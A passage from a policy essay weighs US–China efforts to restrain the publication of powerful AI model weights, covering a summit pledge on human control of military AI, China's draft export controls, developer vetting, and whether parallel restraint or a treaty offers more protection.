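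Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The most specific result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Xinhua, Xi also called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

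None of the published results mentions model weights. The exchange on testing comes closest, because a common test would be the first step toward a ceiling on publication. The incident channel could be useful after a release, for example if American investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model and wanted its developer's help.

The dispute over chips makes further progress harder. Washington tightened its restrictions days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced an agreement on publishing weights.

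### Restraint without a treaty

Developers in both countries have already begun vetting users, withholding weights or leaving attack skills out of training. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planners are also speeding up new safety standards for developers. These steps point in the same direction, but nobody negotiated them, and each company or government acted for its own reasons.

Parallel restraint could work surprisingly well. Suppose that caution cuts each of the eight developers' chance of publishing in a given year from 20% to 5%. The chance that nobody publishes that year is then 0.95⁸, or 66%. If a treaty instead stopped all five Chinese developers and left the other three at 20%, the chance would be only 51%. Moderate caution by every developer can do more than a perfect rule that covers only some of them, but it requires even the least cautious developer to change.

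So far, Beijing's role in closing the gap is mostly potential. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the draft's size, computing and ranking thresholds as alternatives, so a new model as large as K3 would go on the restricted list for its size alone. But if open-source releases get licences automatically, the list won't restrain developers who publish their models.

The draft may even have encouraged publication in the short run. It exempts technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies an incentive to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is above the size threshold, three weeks after the announcement, but there is no evidence that the draft sped up its release.

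The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* makes the best case against relying on Beijing's controls. The order lets Beijing veto transfers, and Beijing can later withdraw its promise not to use that veto. The controls also cover chip design, large computing clusters and software that lets different makers' chips work together, none of which criminals could misuse as they could a hacking model. The column concludes that the order serves leverage and competition as much as safety. If so, licensing decisions will depend more on the state of the chip dispute than on how dangerous a model is.

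| Restraint | Who can end it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| China's export limits | The ministries in Beijing | Granting licences, or shortening the final list |
| DeepSeek's publication policy | DeepSeek | A revised document |
| Reduced hacking ability in Kimi and Hy4 | Moonshot and Tencent | Keeping the material in when they train the next model |
| Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company | A change of policy, possibly in response to a rival |
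| A treaty | Any party | Withdrawal, usually after a period of notice |

Every entry in the table can be reversed, and a single developer's release, which can't be undone, can quickly end the effect of the others' restraint. Parallel restraint is also fragile because OpenAI's safeguards and DeepSeek's tiers both depend partly on what rivals release. One defection could therefore lead several companies to loosen their restrictions at once.

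A treaty would not remove that weakness, since governments can leave treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Notice is the most useful thing a treaty on weights could add to what companies and ministries already do. Chinese open-weight models have recently taken about six months to catch up with closed ones, and defenders who knew the withdrawal date could spend that time fixing the vulnerabilities that the next release could be used to exploit.
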